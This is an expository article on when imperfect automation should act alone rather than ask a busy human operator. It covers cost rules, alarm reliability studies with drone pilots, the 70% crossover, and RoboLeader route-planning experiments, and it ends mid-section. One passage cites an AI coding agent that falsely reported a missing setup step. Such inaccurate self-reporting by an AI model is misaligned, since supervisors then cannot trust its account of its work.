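# When imperfect automation is better than involving a busy human operator

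## The choice between deciding alone and asking a busy person

*Automation* (2003), a chapter in a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, defines automation roughly as a machine independently carrying out a function that a person used to perform. The degree of independence varies. An autopilot, a radar that classifies contacts or a delivery robot may decide and act by itself, propose an action and wait for a person to approve it, or leave the decision entirely to a person. These systems sometimes make errors, so designers like to keep a person available to catch them. But that person usually has other work, and may answer late or after a hurried look. Whether it is worth asking depends on how often the machine errs, how busy the person is, how much time there is and how serious a mistake would be.

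A robot exploring a collapsed tunnel might find debris blocking its planned route and make no progress for several seconds. It could back up and try a side passage that is probably passable. It could also ask its remote operator to set a waypoint (a point on the map for the robot to drive to), but the operator is talking a rescue team through another part of the site. If the robot calls, it stands still until the operator responds, and the rescue team loses the operator's attention for a while.

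Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, built a system for nearly this situation. They tested it against a simple rule that raises an alert when the robot has moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, or when the explored area has not grown for 10 seconds. This rule ignores whether the operator can help. Their system learns from past missions to estimate how much progress the robot would make by itself and how much progress tends to follow an intervention. It favours calling the operator when it expects little progress from the robot alone and much more after an intervention. They report more efficient exploration and fewer unnecessary alerts than with the fixed thresholds. That result concerns the timing of requests and does not show whether a robot does better with an operator than without one. Robinson and colleagues made that comparison in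 search-and-rescue missions in 2022. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports that they found some interventions helped, such as steering robots around difficult terrain, while others were unneeded or made things worse.

### Four stages and ten levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In the tunnel, the robot acquires information with its sensors and analyses it by building a map and detecting that it has stopped advancing. It then decides to take the side passage rather than call for help, and acts by driving. A machine can perform each stage fully, partly or not at all. The degree of automation is how many stages it performs and how fully it performs them. A call for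 help returns only the decision to the person, while the robot still does the sensing and drives to the waypoint.

The value of automation depends on which stage is automated. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* and concluded that automating the other three stages generally brings more benefit and less trouble than automating decisions. This is a reason for caution, since the robot either goes ahead or asks at the decision stage. But the conclusion generalises over many kinds of task, and it cannot settle a case in which the person has only ten seconds and is doing two other jobs.

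The person's share of the deciding stage can vary a good deal. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes ten levels of this share for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and researchers have used them ever since. The table groups the levels by what the person still has to do.

| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
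| 1 | Nothing | Decides unaided |
| 2–4 | Lists options or recommends one | Chooses, and may ignore the advice |
| 5 | Proposes an action and waits | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Announces an action, then carries it out after a set time | Can veto it within that time |
| 7–9 | Acts, and may or may not report afterwards | Learns of the action later, if at all |
| 10 | Decides and acts | Has no part in it |

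Decision involvement is how much of a decision remains with the person, and it decreases from the top of the table to the bottom. At level 5, management by consent, the automation acts only after a person approves. At level 6, management by exception, it acts unless a person vetoes in time. The two can look almost identical on a screen, with the same proposal and buttons, but they differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Under consent, the tunnel robot stays in front of the debris until somebody answers, while under exception it backs up after, say, ten seconds. Busy people often do nothing, so the default frequently determines the outcome.

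Irons and colleagues call the ten levels contentious, partly because the levels leave out how person and machine work together. They prefer to distinguish automation (the machine does the whole task), augmentation (it informs a person who decides) and collaboration (the two go back and forth). The older scale is still useful for a supervisor with little time, because it shows whose action the system is waiting for.

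### Errors and attention

Reliability is the share of cases in which the automation is right. In a detection task, an error can be a miss (failing to report something that is there) or a false alarm (reporting something that is not). The two are rarely equally harmful, but a single reliability figure does not distinguish between them.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one case in a hundred contains a real fault, that a miss costs 1,000 and that a false alarm costs 10. A detector that misses half of the faults and never raises a false alarm is right in 99.5% of cases. A detector that misses nothing and raises a false alarm in 0.5% of normal cases is also right in about 99.5% of cases. The expected cost per case is 5 for the first detector and about 0.05 for the second, a hundredfold difference, although they are right about equally often. Automation effectiveness, meaning how well the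 automation decides when it acts alone, therefore has to take into account its speed and the costs of its errors, as well as its error rates.

Task load is the number of tasks an operator receives in a fixed time. Workload is the demand those tasks make on the operator's limited attention and time. Irons and colleagues point out that workload depends on the operator's capacity at that moment as well as on the task load. Six requests an hour that an idle operator could handle easily would seriously burden one who is landing a drone. Multitasking, which means doing or supervising several tasks that compete for the same attention, adds to the burden. *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* reviews a theory in which two tasks interfere more the harder they are and the more they draw on the same mental resources. An operator watching one video feed will therefore usually cope better with a spoken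 question than with a second feed.

A busy person may also accept automated suggestions without adequate checking, a tendency called automation bias. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that the automation fails to report. Heavy workload appears to strengthen this bias. This is a problem for management by consent, because approval still takes the person's time but involves less of the scrutiny that was supposed to justify it.

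### Automation alone, a person alone, and the mixtures

Studies of automation compare different things, and people often quote the result of one comparison in support of another. In the tunnel there are at least four arrangements to keep apart:

- automation alone, in which the robot picks the side passage and goes
- a person alone, who picks a route from the raw video with no advice
- a person with an aid, who picks a route after seeing the robot's recommendation or warning
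- a person approving, who accepts or refuses the route that the robot proposes

Evidence that a robot beats an unaided operator, or that an aid improves the operator's choices, does not show whether the robot beats an operator with an aid. The often-quoted figure of about 70% reliability, below which an aid is said to stop helping, applies to the comparison between operators with and without an aid. It does not set a minimum for automation that acts alone.

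Adding a person to a machine can lower performance. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), thirty people worked on a simulated control task at several levels of automation. Performance was significantly worse when the person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone. This was only one laboratory task, and it involved generating options rather than approving a finished proposal.

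A person who takes back control from an AI is still not working unaided. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) discusses an AI agent that, while working on software, tried to read a file through the wrong path, although an earlier search had located the file. The agent later reported that a setup step was missing when the code it had inspected contained that step. A supervisor who sees the failed read might reasonably step in. But in the arrangement the paper calls human-directed, the AI's suggestions still enter the work, so its mistakes can still get through, and the supervisor has to decide how much effort to put into checking the suggestions.

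### The basic cost rule

Once the comparison is clear, the choice between acting and asking comes down to expected cost. The automation should decide when

$$e_a C < e_h(w)\,C + d(w)\,c + s$$

On the left, $e_a$ is the automation's error rate and $C$ is the loss from an error, so $e_a C$ is the average loss from letting the automation decide. On the right, $e_h(w)$ is the person's error rate when their workload is $w$. The delay before the person answers is $d(w)$ seconds, and $c$ is the harm or loss that builds up during each second of waiting. The last term, $s$, is the harm the interruption does to the person's other tasks. Both $e_h$ and $d$ depend on $w$ because a busier person tends to answer later and less accurately.

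This rule builds on an expected-value test that Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The test uses the miss and false-alarm probabilities of each, the losses from wrong decisions and gains from right ones, and the prior probability of a failure. It splits the product $e_a C$ into two parts, one for misses and one for false alarms, as in the example of the two detectors. The terms for delay and interruption extend the test to a person who has something else to do.

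In a hypothetical example of the rule, the automation errs in 10% of cases and the person in 4%. The person takes 20 seconds to answer, with a penalty of 0.5 for each second of waiting and 3 for the interruption. Asking therefore carries a penalty of 13, not counting any errors.

| Cost of an error | Person's error rate | Automation decides | Person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | 10 | 4 + 10 + 3 = 17 |
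| 1,000 | 4% | 100 | 40 + 10 + 3 = 53 |
| 1,000 | 12% | 100 | 120 + 10 + 3 = 133 |

The automation should decide when the error cost is 100, even though it errs two and a half times as often as the person, but the person should decide when the error cost is 1,000. The switch comes at an error cost of about 217, where the person's advantage of six percentage points offsets the cost of asking, which is 13. If the person replied within 6 seconds, asking would be better even at an error cost of 100.

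In the last row, the person is overloaded and errs in 12% of cases, so automation is again the better choice. It was already the better choice once the person's error rate under load passed 8.7%, even though the person was still more accurate than the machine at that point. Above 10%, the person is less accurate, so no error cost $C$ is high enough to justify asking. This qualifies a common piece of advice. Irons and colleagues note that Parasuraman and colleagues recommended only low to moderate automation of decisions and actions when the stakes are high, because a person may have to take over from a failed system. High stakes do favour whichever is more accurate, but the person's accuracy has to be measured at the workload they will actually have.

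The person's error rate in the rule must also belong to the right arrangement. An operator who errs in 4% of cases when working out a route from scratch will not necessarily err in 4% when approving routes. Let $b$ be the share of wrong proposals that the operator approves and $r$ the share of right proposals that the operator refuses. Suppose also that refusing a wrong proposal always leads to the correct action, and that refusing a right one always leads to a wrong action. Approval then produces an error rate of

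$$e_h = e_a b + (1 - e_a)\,r$$

In the same invented example, the automation errs in 10% of cases. A careful operator who approves 30% of its wrong proposals and refuses 1% of its right ones lowers the error rate to 3.9%. A hurried operator who approves 70% of the wrong ones and refuses 2% of the right ones lowers it only to 8.8%. If each error counts as a loss of 1,000, the average loss per case is 100 for the automation alone and 101 with the hurried operator (88 from errors and 13 from the approval itself). The system would therefore do very slightly better without the hurried operator's approval, even though that operator catches three in ten wrong proposals.

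*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) works out a similar rule for a simulated robot arm that has failed at a task. The arm can carry out the repair that matches its own diagnosis, or ask a person one question and then act. A correct repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong repair adds 10, and a question adds 3, which covers both the waiting and the interruption. The simulated person gives the right answer 80% of the time, an unhelpful one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. The robot should ask when its own diagnosis is right less than about 59% of the time. At 40% accuracy, the average penalty is 7.0 for acting alone and 5.4 for asking; at 80%, it is 3.0 for acting alone and 4.8 for asking. If the penalty for a question rises to 6, the threshold falls to 24%, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

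Their simulated person performs equally well at any hour. A distracted person might be right 50% of the time, unhelpful 40% and wrong 10%. With these numbers, which are again invented, the threshold in the same formula drops from 59% to 33%. The robot with 40% accuracy, which should have asked the attentive person, should now act on its own diagnosis (7.0 against 7.4).

The same paper gives evidence against relying on a model's own estimate of its accuracy. The researchers gave the diagnosis to six open vision-language models, which take both images and text. The models' stated confidence carried no information about whether they were right, and a fourfold change in the penalty for asking a question did not affect how readily they asked. In three of six combinations of model and failure type, moving the option "cannot be determined" from the end of the answer list to the beginning cut refusals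 from 78–100% to 0–6%. These were small models, of 7 to 16 billion parameters, and larger ones may judge themselves better. Still, a designer who wants to apply the cost rule should take $e_a$ from a test on cases with known answers, not from the model itself.

The terms for delay and interruption are harder to determine when several machines share one person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several AI agents, each with its own task and one missing piece of information, which the agent can look for in old records or request from the person. The person is free only in some periods and answers at most one question at a time. If the person is free in one period out of five, a lone question waits five periods on average, counting the one when the answer comes. It may wait much longer if other questions are in the queue.

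Wang and colleagues assign separate costs to each period of delay, to notifying the person, and to the time spent answering. They prove that no ranking of questions that considers each agent separately is optimal, because one agent's question delays the others. In the cost rule, $s$ includes the waiting cost that a question imposes on every other machine in the queue. On 864 synthetic cases, a policy that estimates how pairs of tasks delay each other cut total cost by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

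Their model also shows that an agent with other work to do loses little while its question is pending, and may do better to ask early. The tunnel robot has nothing else to do, so it loses time as soon as it starts waiting. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly, so it accounts for the demands on their attention but not for the mistakes they might make when tired or hurried.

### Correlated errors, lost skill and responsibility

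The cost rule uses average error rates, which hide errors that occur together. Fog that obscures the robot's camera also obscures the view of an operator looking through that camera, so an operator with an excellent overall record may do poorly on precisely the cases the robot sends. In Pathak and Krishna's experiments, the best image-based classifier identified the cause of a failed grasp only about 55% of the time, while a classifier that used the robot's force measurements reached 99%. They did not test whether human observers do better than the image classifiers. If people do no better, asking someone who sees only the video adds delay and very little else, and the robot should use its own force sensor instead. Errors can also coincide across machines. A hundred robots running the same software may all misjudge the same kind of debris on the same morning, and the expected loss per decision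 does not show that these losses will occur together.

The rule also leaves out skill. It treats $e_h$ as fixed for a given person and workload, but people who seldom make a decision get worse at it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined the classic arrangement in industrial plants, where the operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions, and argued that automation may enlarge the problems with human operators instead of removing them. For example, an operator who errs in 4% of cases this year may err in 8% after a year of watching the automation decide. The cost rule would then favour the automation even more strongly, partly because following the rule had reduced the operator's practice. Irons and colleagues advise against full automation where workers must stay able to do the task by hand, and the laboratory evidence on recovery from failures gives some support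 to that advice. A designer could add the value of practice to the rule as a credit for asking, but would have to estimate it over years, whereas the other terms describe a single decision.

The rule does not account for responsibility. $C$ is the same whoever gets the blame, but who gets it matters a great deal to the people involved. Irons and colleagues cite the principle that people should have control over the decisions for which others hold them responsible. A busy approver may have the responsibility without much of the control. In a discussion of self-driving cars recorded by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory bodies, a speaker named Ito used the term "moral crumple zone" for the driver who must supervise the car on a road so dull that paying attention is practically impossible, and who still answers for the crash. The hurried operator who approves 70% of wrong proposals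 is in much the same position, because each approval makes the operator answerable for a decision that the machine in effect made.

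## Warning aids for drone operators with several tasks

Many aids for busy operators monitor something the operator has no time to watch and sound an alarm when it seems to go wrong. They propose nothing for the operator to approve or veto. The operator still decides whether there is a fault and what to do about it, so decision involvement stays high. These aids are meant to save attention, but in simulated drone flights, aids that made frequent errors saved little of it, and the busiest pilots did worse with them than with no aid.

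### Failing gauges during a drone mission

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), 39 student pilots each flew a simulated drone through ten mission legs, one of them for practice. Each pilot had three tasks. The most important was to fly to a given place, circle it, steer a camera and answer a question about what was there, such as which weapons stood on the south side of a building. On the way, the pilot searched the camera picture for small camouflaged targets. The pilot also had to watch a set of gauges and report any system failure. Ten failures occurred, each lasting 30 seconds, and the screen then flashed red if the pilot had missed the failure.

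Only the gauge task had an aid, an audible alarm. One group of pilots flew without it, and another had an alarm that was never wrong. Two other groups had alarms that made four errors over the ten failures, which the researchers rated as 60% reliable. In one version three of the four errors were false alarms, and in the other three were misses. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect but not how often it would happen.

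| | No aid | Perfect aid | 60% reliable, mostly false alarms | 60% reliable, mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, light load | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time, light load | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Failures detected, heavy load | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, heavy load | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Camouflaged targets detected, light load | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
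| Share of gaze on the gauges, light load | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

Under "heavy load", the failure came while the pilot was busy inspecting a target with the camera. Under light load, every group caught every failure, and even the poor alarms cut response time by more than half. Under heavy load, the poor alarms hurt performance. Pilots with no aid caught 92% of failures, while pilots whose alarm was prone to false alarms caught 42% and took twice as long to respond. These percentages are rough because each group had only about ten pilots, and each pilot faced only a few heavy-load failures. But the differences are large, and statistical tests support an effect of reliability under heavy load.

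Performance on the main flying task hardly differed between groups, which suggests that the pilots prioritized it and let their performance on the other tasks suffer instead. The search for camouflaged targets seemed to suffer most with the miss-prone alarm, although that result was only marginally significant. Even the perfect alarm did not improve the search.

The alarm prone to false alarms sounded for nine of the ten failures, but the busy pilots who heard it reported fewer than half. A device that responded automatically to every alarm would have dealt with nine failures and responded unnecessarily three times. That may be acceptable if responding means switching to a backup pump, but it clearly isn't if it means shutting down the only engine. Wickens and colleagues did not test such a device, so their experiment shows only that a busy person can miss much of the information an alarm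 provides.

### Trusting silence and obeying alarms

Wickens and colleagues explain these results with a distinction between reliance and compliance that Meyer introduced in 2001. An operator who relies on an alarm assumes that all is well while it is quiet, and so leaves the gauges alone. An operator who complies with an alarm drops other work and responds when it sounds. Misses should reduce reliance, because silence no longer guarantees that all is well. False alarms should reduce compliance, because an alarm is often not worth the interruption.

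Records of where the pilots looked fit this account fairly well. Pilots whose alarm tended to miss failures spent 18.6% of their viewing time on the gauges, more than pilots with no alarm. They took that time mainly from the camera picture, and it did not help them catch more failures. When their alarm sounded, they looked at the gauges within 4 seconds on average, about as fast as pilots with the perfect alarm.

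Pilots whose aid was prone to false alarms took 16 seconds to look. Wickens and colleagues estimate that they then spent about 7 seconds longer checking the gauges before responding than pilots with the perfect aid did. This estimate is somewhat uncertain because it combines two measures that do not match perfectly. Pilots without an aid took an average of 19 seconds to first look but only 11.5 seconds to respond, so the two averages probably do not cover the same events.

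If false alarms damaged only compliance, an operator could safely ignore the gauges whenever the alarm was silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with a simpler simulation and aids that made many more errors. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target under control while they monitored a gauge. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Students had to work out its current value and check whether it was within, for example, 800 of 5,500. The gauge failed in half of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. Two of the aids were right in 60% of trials. All 32 of one aid's errors were false alarms, and all 32 of the other's were misses.

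After a genuine alarm, students with the aid prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond, against 0.41 seconds with a perfect aid and 0.37 with the aid prone to misses. This drop in compliance was expected, but their joystick control was also poor before any failure or alarm in a trial. Their tracking error then averaged 243, compared with 182 for the aid prone to misses and roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect aid or none. The aid prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so students didn't need to check the gauge while it was silent, but they seem to have kept checking.

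Dixon and colleagues suggest that a false alarm is more noticeable than a miss. The operator hears it, looks at the gauge and sees at once that the aid was wrong, whereas a miss may go unnoticed until the end of the trial. After enough false alarms, people may distrust the aid in general without working out which of its signals are unreliable. The sheer number of alarms may also be disruptive. Earlier drone experiments by Dixon and Wickens, in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, had suggested the same conclusion, but according to Dixon and colleagues their measures of the other tasks were too weak to confirm it.

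However, Wickens and Colcombe reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007) that false alarms could help the other task. Student pilots did a tracking task while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course, with an alert that was right in 75% of cases. Over 80 aircraft, the alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in one experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in another. With more false alarms, the pilots complied less with the alert but tracked better and judged conflicts more accurately.

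According to Wickens and Colcombe, an alert that rarely misses lets people leave the display alone while it is silent but interrupts them more often. Which effect is stronger may depend on how many alarms are false and how much work it takes to check one. In their second experiment about 28% of alarms were false, compared with 44% in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, where each check also required mental arithmetic. These differences could explain the conflicting results, but neither experiment varied the two factors separately. It is too early to tell designers that either false alarms or misses are always worse. Designers face the same choice when a robot's route planner can either overlook obstacles or report ones that do not exist.

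False alarms are also likely to be far more common outside the laboratory, where the events that alarms are meant to detect are usually rare. If an aid detects 93% of faults and raises a false alarm in 7% of normal cases, 93% of its alarms are genuine when half of all cases are faults. When one case in a hundred is a fault, only about 12% are genuine, although the aid is still right in 93% of cases. An operator who finds that seven alarms in eight are false will probably distrust the aid, whatever its reliability figure. Wickens and Colcombe note that in some air traffic control systems well over half of the conflict alarms may be false.

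### The crossover at 70% reliability

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), a synthesis of 20 studies and 35 data points, Wickens and Dixon concluded that people with an aid tend to do worse than people without one when the aid's reliability falls below about 0.70. The drone experiments suggest why people do not just ignore an unreliable aid. An alarm interrupts the operator whether or not it is right, and an operator who distrusts it still has to spend time checking.

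*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical report for the FAA, explains how Wickens and Dixon derived the figure. It counts 16 studies in the synthesis, not 20. Wickens and Dixon included an experiment only if the operator could see the raw data, the experiment compared an imperfect aid with no aid, the aid's reliability could be calculated, and participants knew that the aid could err. They scored each comparison 1 if performance was significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons received 2 or −2, when an experiment had several levels of reliability and performance also differed significantly between them. Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line to the scores, with reliability as the predictor. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval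 of 0.63 to 0.77.

This method is coarse, because a score of 0 can mean either that the aid made no difference or that the experiment had too few participants to detect an effect, and a score of 1 can mean an improvement of any size.

Wickens and Dixon reported that performance depended more strongly on an aid's reliability when workload was high. They inferred that busy people rely on even an imperfect aid to save attention for their other tasks, and the heavy-load results in the drone experiment fit this. A stronger dependence means larger gains from good aids and larger losses from bad ones, but it does not show that the crossover between gain and loss moves to a higher or lower reliability for busy people.

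Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis because the FAA wanted to know whether software that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers. They dropped seven of the earlier studies, mostly because these lacked a proper comparison with unaided performance, and added three others. That left 12 studies and 34 comparisons. Instead of scores, they used effect sizes, which express the difference between aided and unaided performance in standard deviations:

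$$\text{effect size} = 7.11 \times \text{reliability} - 4.64$$

This line crosses zero at 0.65, close to the original figure. But when Rein and colleagues resampled the data a million times, the 95% interval for the crossover ran from 0.39 to 0.72. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in effect size. Neither the hit rate nor the share of alarms that were genuine predicted an aid's benefit. The evidence on false-alarm rates was weak and depended on four data points.

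All of the negative effects came from two studies by the same research group, which used very similar simulated flying tasks. Without them there would be no crossover. One was the set of drone experiments by Dixon and Wickens, in which an aid with 80% reliability had effects of −0.33 and −0.02, while the fitted line predicts about +1. By contrast, in a laboratory visual search with no other task, an aid with 67% reliability had effects of around +3.

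In the data that Rein and colleagues list, the aid helped in every comparison where the aided task was the participant's only task. All nine negative effects came from lower-priority tasks that people did alongside a more important one. No single-task study tested an aid below 67% reliability, so more reliable aids could partly explain this pattern. Still, the 0.70 figure seems to reflect the effect of having several tasks more than any general property of 70% reliability.

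Reliability also depends on how many correct silences are counted, and the right number is not obvious. The FAA's conflict software makes predictions up to 20 minutes ahead, and most pairs of aircraft never come near each other. When Rein and colleagues counted a large set of these uneventful pairs as correct silences, the software's reliability was above the entire confidence interval for the crossover, but it fell below the entire interval when they counted none. The "60%" rating for the alarms in the drone flights involves the same choice, because it compares four errors with ten failures and leaves out the time the alarms were correctly silent while the gauges were normal.

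A more recent experiment supports only part of the crossover claim. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked students to judge whether easy and difficult shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse. The students had advice that was 82% reliable, advice that was 50% reliable (no better than chance), or no advice. In the experiment that mixed all three conditions at random, the 82% aid made the 36 students more accurate on difficult shapes but not on easy ones. The 50% aid did not significantly change their accuracy. Both aids slowed the students down.

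In a separate experiment with one kind of aid per session, the 50% aid again slowed students down, while the 82% aid improved accuracy on difficult shapes by only about one percentage point, a difference that could easily be chance. So an aid well below the crossover slowed people down without clearly reducing their accuracy, and an aid above it was useful mainly when the person found the task hard. The experiments used only two levels of reliability, so they cannot locate a crossover on their own. The results may also make the aids look better than they are. In the experiment with separate sessions, Zhang and colleagues removed four students who were right less than half the time on difficult shapes when the 82% aid was wrong. They took this as a sign of disengagement, but these could equally be the students with the strongest automation bias.

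0.70 is a reasonable warning sign for an alarm that competes with other work for the operator's attention, but it should not be used as a pass mark. The figure comes from comparing people with and without an aid, so it does not justify letting automation act alone.

The gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues does allow a comparison with automation alone. Without a person, their aids would have been right in 60% of trials. The rates at which students agreed with each kind of correct and incorrect signal imply that students were right in about 82% of trials with the aid prone to false alarms, and about 89% with the aid prone to misses. Students without an aid were right in about 94%, if they were equally willing to make either kind of error. A designer should have removed these aids and kept the person. Letting the aids decide alone would have been by far the least accurate choice, and under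 the cost rule only a very high cost of interruption or delay could have justified it.

### Whether a person adds anything to a good aid

The position changes when the aid is better than the person. Signal detection theory, which studies how well an observer can tell a signal from noise, gives a benchmark for what the two could achieve together. An observer's evidence varies from case to case, and on average it is stronger when a signal is present. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′. It can be calculated from the observer's hit rate and false-alarm rate:

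$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the observer is guessing, and higher values mean better discrimination, whether the observer is cautious or quick to report a signal.

Suppose that a person with sensitivity $d'_h$ and an aid with sensitivity $d'_a$ examine the same case, and that their random errors are independent. The best way to combine their evidence is to weight each by its own d′ and add the two. The averages for signal and noise are then $d'^2_h + d'^2_a$ apart, while the standard deviation of the sum is the square root of the same quantity. Dividing one by the other gives

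$$d'_{team} = \sqrt{d'^2_h + d'^2_a}$$

If a person has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5 and an aid has a sensitivity of 3, the ideal team reaches 3.35. When signals and noise are equally common and judgments are unbiased, these values correspond to accuracies of about 77% for the person, 93% for the aid and 95% for the team. Even with perfect cooperation, the person adds only about two percentage points to the aid's accuracy.

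To gain those two points, somebody has to know when this person's evidence is unusually strong or this aid's is unusually weak. When the two disagree, the aid is right about 80% of the time. If they exchange only a yes or a no, the best policy is therefore to follow the aid every time, and the person adds nothing.

The independence assumption also matters. If the random errors of the same person and aid had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both relied on one foggy camera, the ideal team's d′ would be 3.0, the same as the aid's alone. A person who looks at different evidence may therefore help more than a more accurate person who looks at the same picture as the aid.

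Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how close people come to this ideal. In three experiments, 113 participants saw a square of random blue and orange dots and judged which colour was more common. The task was difficult because the split was 52% to 48%. Each participant made 100 judgements alone and 100 with an aid that had a d′ of 3. The researchers told participants the aid was right 93% of the time, and participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. In two of the experiments the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, and in one of these the participants gained or lost points for their answers.

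The conditions favoured a useful human contribution. The aid's errors were random and unrelated to how a picture looked, so a person had a fair chance of catching them, and participants could take as long as they liked. The aid raised their d′ by 0.54 on average across the three experiments. But their d′ with the aid was still 1.00 below that of the ideal combination, and 0.29 below that of the participant or the aid alone, whichever was better. For the average participant the aid was better, so participants would generally have done better to copy its answer every time.

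The table compares these results with those from the gauge experiment. The accuracies are calculated from the published hit rates, false-alarm rates and agreement rates. The unaided accuracy for the gauge experiment is estimated from d′.

| Experiment | Aid alone | Person without aid | Person with aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, aid prone to false alarms | 60% | about 94% | 82% |
| Dixon and colleagues, aid prone to misses | 60% | about 94% | 89% |
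| Bartlett and McCarley | 93% | about 84% | about 90% |

People do better on the dot pictures with the aid than without it, but the aid does better still on its own. Its error rate is 7%, compared with about 10% for a person using it. Under the cost rule, asking that person is therefore never worthwhile if all errors are equally serious.

The participants' main mistake was to give the aid too little weight. Ideally, a person would require much less evidence to choose orange after the aid had indicated orange, and much more after it had indicated blue. According to the model that Bartlett and McCarley find most plausible, participants adjusted in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. Participants also seem to have ignored the numbers showing how strong the aid's evidence was, since they did no better with them than without them.

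*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a conference abstract, reports that teams of a person and an aid were substantially less efficient at combining judgements than pairs of people. So the weak results don't seem to be due only to people being unable to use a second opinion.

Bartlett and McCarley suggest a simple rule, that people should follow the aid when its evidence is strong and otherwise decide for themselves. With an aid like theirs and a person who is right 84% of the time, this rule could raise accuracy to nearly 96% while the person judges only about 15% of cases. Referring only selected cases to a busy operator follows the same logic.

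Their participants had only one task, though, and it is hard to predict how a second would change the result. Busy people would probably judge the pictures less accurately and have less to add to the aid's judgment. But they might also defer to the aid more, which would raise accuracy because this aid is so good. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Rieger and Manzey that put people under time pressure. The aid reduced the harm from time pressure, but people using it still performed worse than the aid would have done alone.

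The dot task also counts all errors equally and shows the person only the picture. A drone pilot may know that a sensor was replaced that morning, or that a particular false alarm would abort the mission. If the pilot has time to use such knowledge, it could justify a check that would not be worthwhile based on average accuracies alone.

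## One soldier supervising several ground robots

Soldiers who control ground robots may already have a full-time job. *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks* describes Mitchell's 2005 workload model of the crew of a future tank. The gunner was overloaded less often than the commander or the driver, and so seemed the best candidate to control a robot as well. But at times the simulated gunner stopped looking for targets to deal with the robot, which could be catastrophic in a real battle.

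Much of this gunner's work is deciding where each robot should go next, so an alarm would provide little relief. RoboLeader, a program developed by the US Army Research Laboratory, takes over some of that work. It collects information from a team of robots and plans a new route when one meets an obstacle or new intelligence arrives. In the Army's experiments, it drew the new route on a map, and the operator either clicked to accept it or dragged the waypoints elsewhere. Under this arrangement, called management by consent, a busy operator still has to look at every plan.

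### A planner that makes no mistakes

Chen and Barnes (2012), in an article reprinted in the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems* (2013), first tested a version of RoboLeader that was always right. Thirty people each supervised four simulated robots in one mission and eight in another, searching the robots' video for armed insurgents and roadside bombs. Six times in each mission, an event required a new route for one of the robots. One group received RoboLeader's proposed routes, and the other planned the routes themselves.

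With four robots, people with RoboLeader found 77% of the targets and people without it found 75%. The two groups also did about equally well (49% correct with RoboLeader and 46% without) on questions about the mission, such as which robot was closest to a certain area. These questions measure situation awareness, a person's knowledge of what is going on around them. People with RoboLeader rated their workload slightly lower, but that difference could be due to chance. Both groups found a smaller share of the targets with eight robots than with four.

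RoboLeader shortened the missions from an average of 23.8 minutes to 20.7. These times exclude the minutes that people spent changing routes, so the gain probably came from RoboLeader planning more efficient routes than the operators did. It did not noticeably free the operators' attention for other tasks, but the groups were small and the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The experiment also had no condition in which RoboLeader's plans took effect without approval, which could have added little because every plan in the simulation was right.

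### A planner that errs

*Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* (Chen, Barnes and Kenny, 2011) tested a RoboLeader that made mistakes. Chen and Barnes describe what appears to be the same experiment more fully. Forty people each supervised four robots in two missions that lasted about 30 minutes apiece. They looked for ten armed insurgents among about 600 civilians, and one mission also included about 600 armed friendly soldiers. At the same time, they revised routes, reset any of four gauges that went out of range, and answered a spoken question every 30 seconds.

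Each participant worked with one of four versions of RoboLeader. The researchers told participants whether their version tended towards false alarms or misses, and roughly how reliable it was.

| Version | Events needing a new route | Events for which RoboLeader proposed one | Unnecessary proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% reliable, false alarms | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 90% reliable, false alarms | 5 | 5 | 1 |
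| 60% reliable, misses | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 90% reliable, misses | 10 | 8 | 0 |

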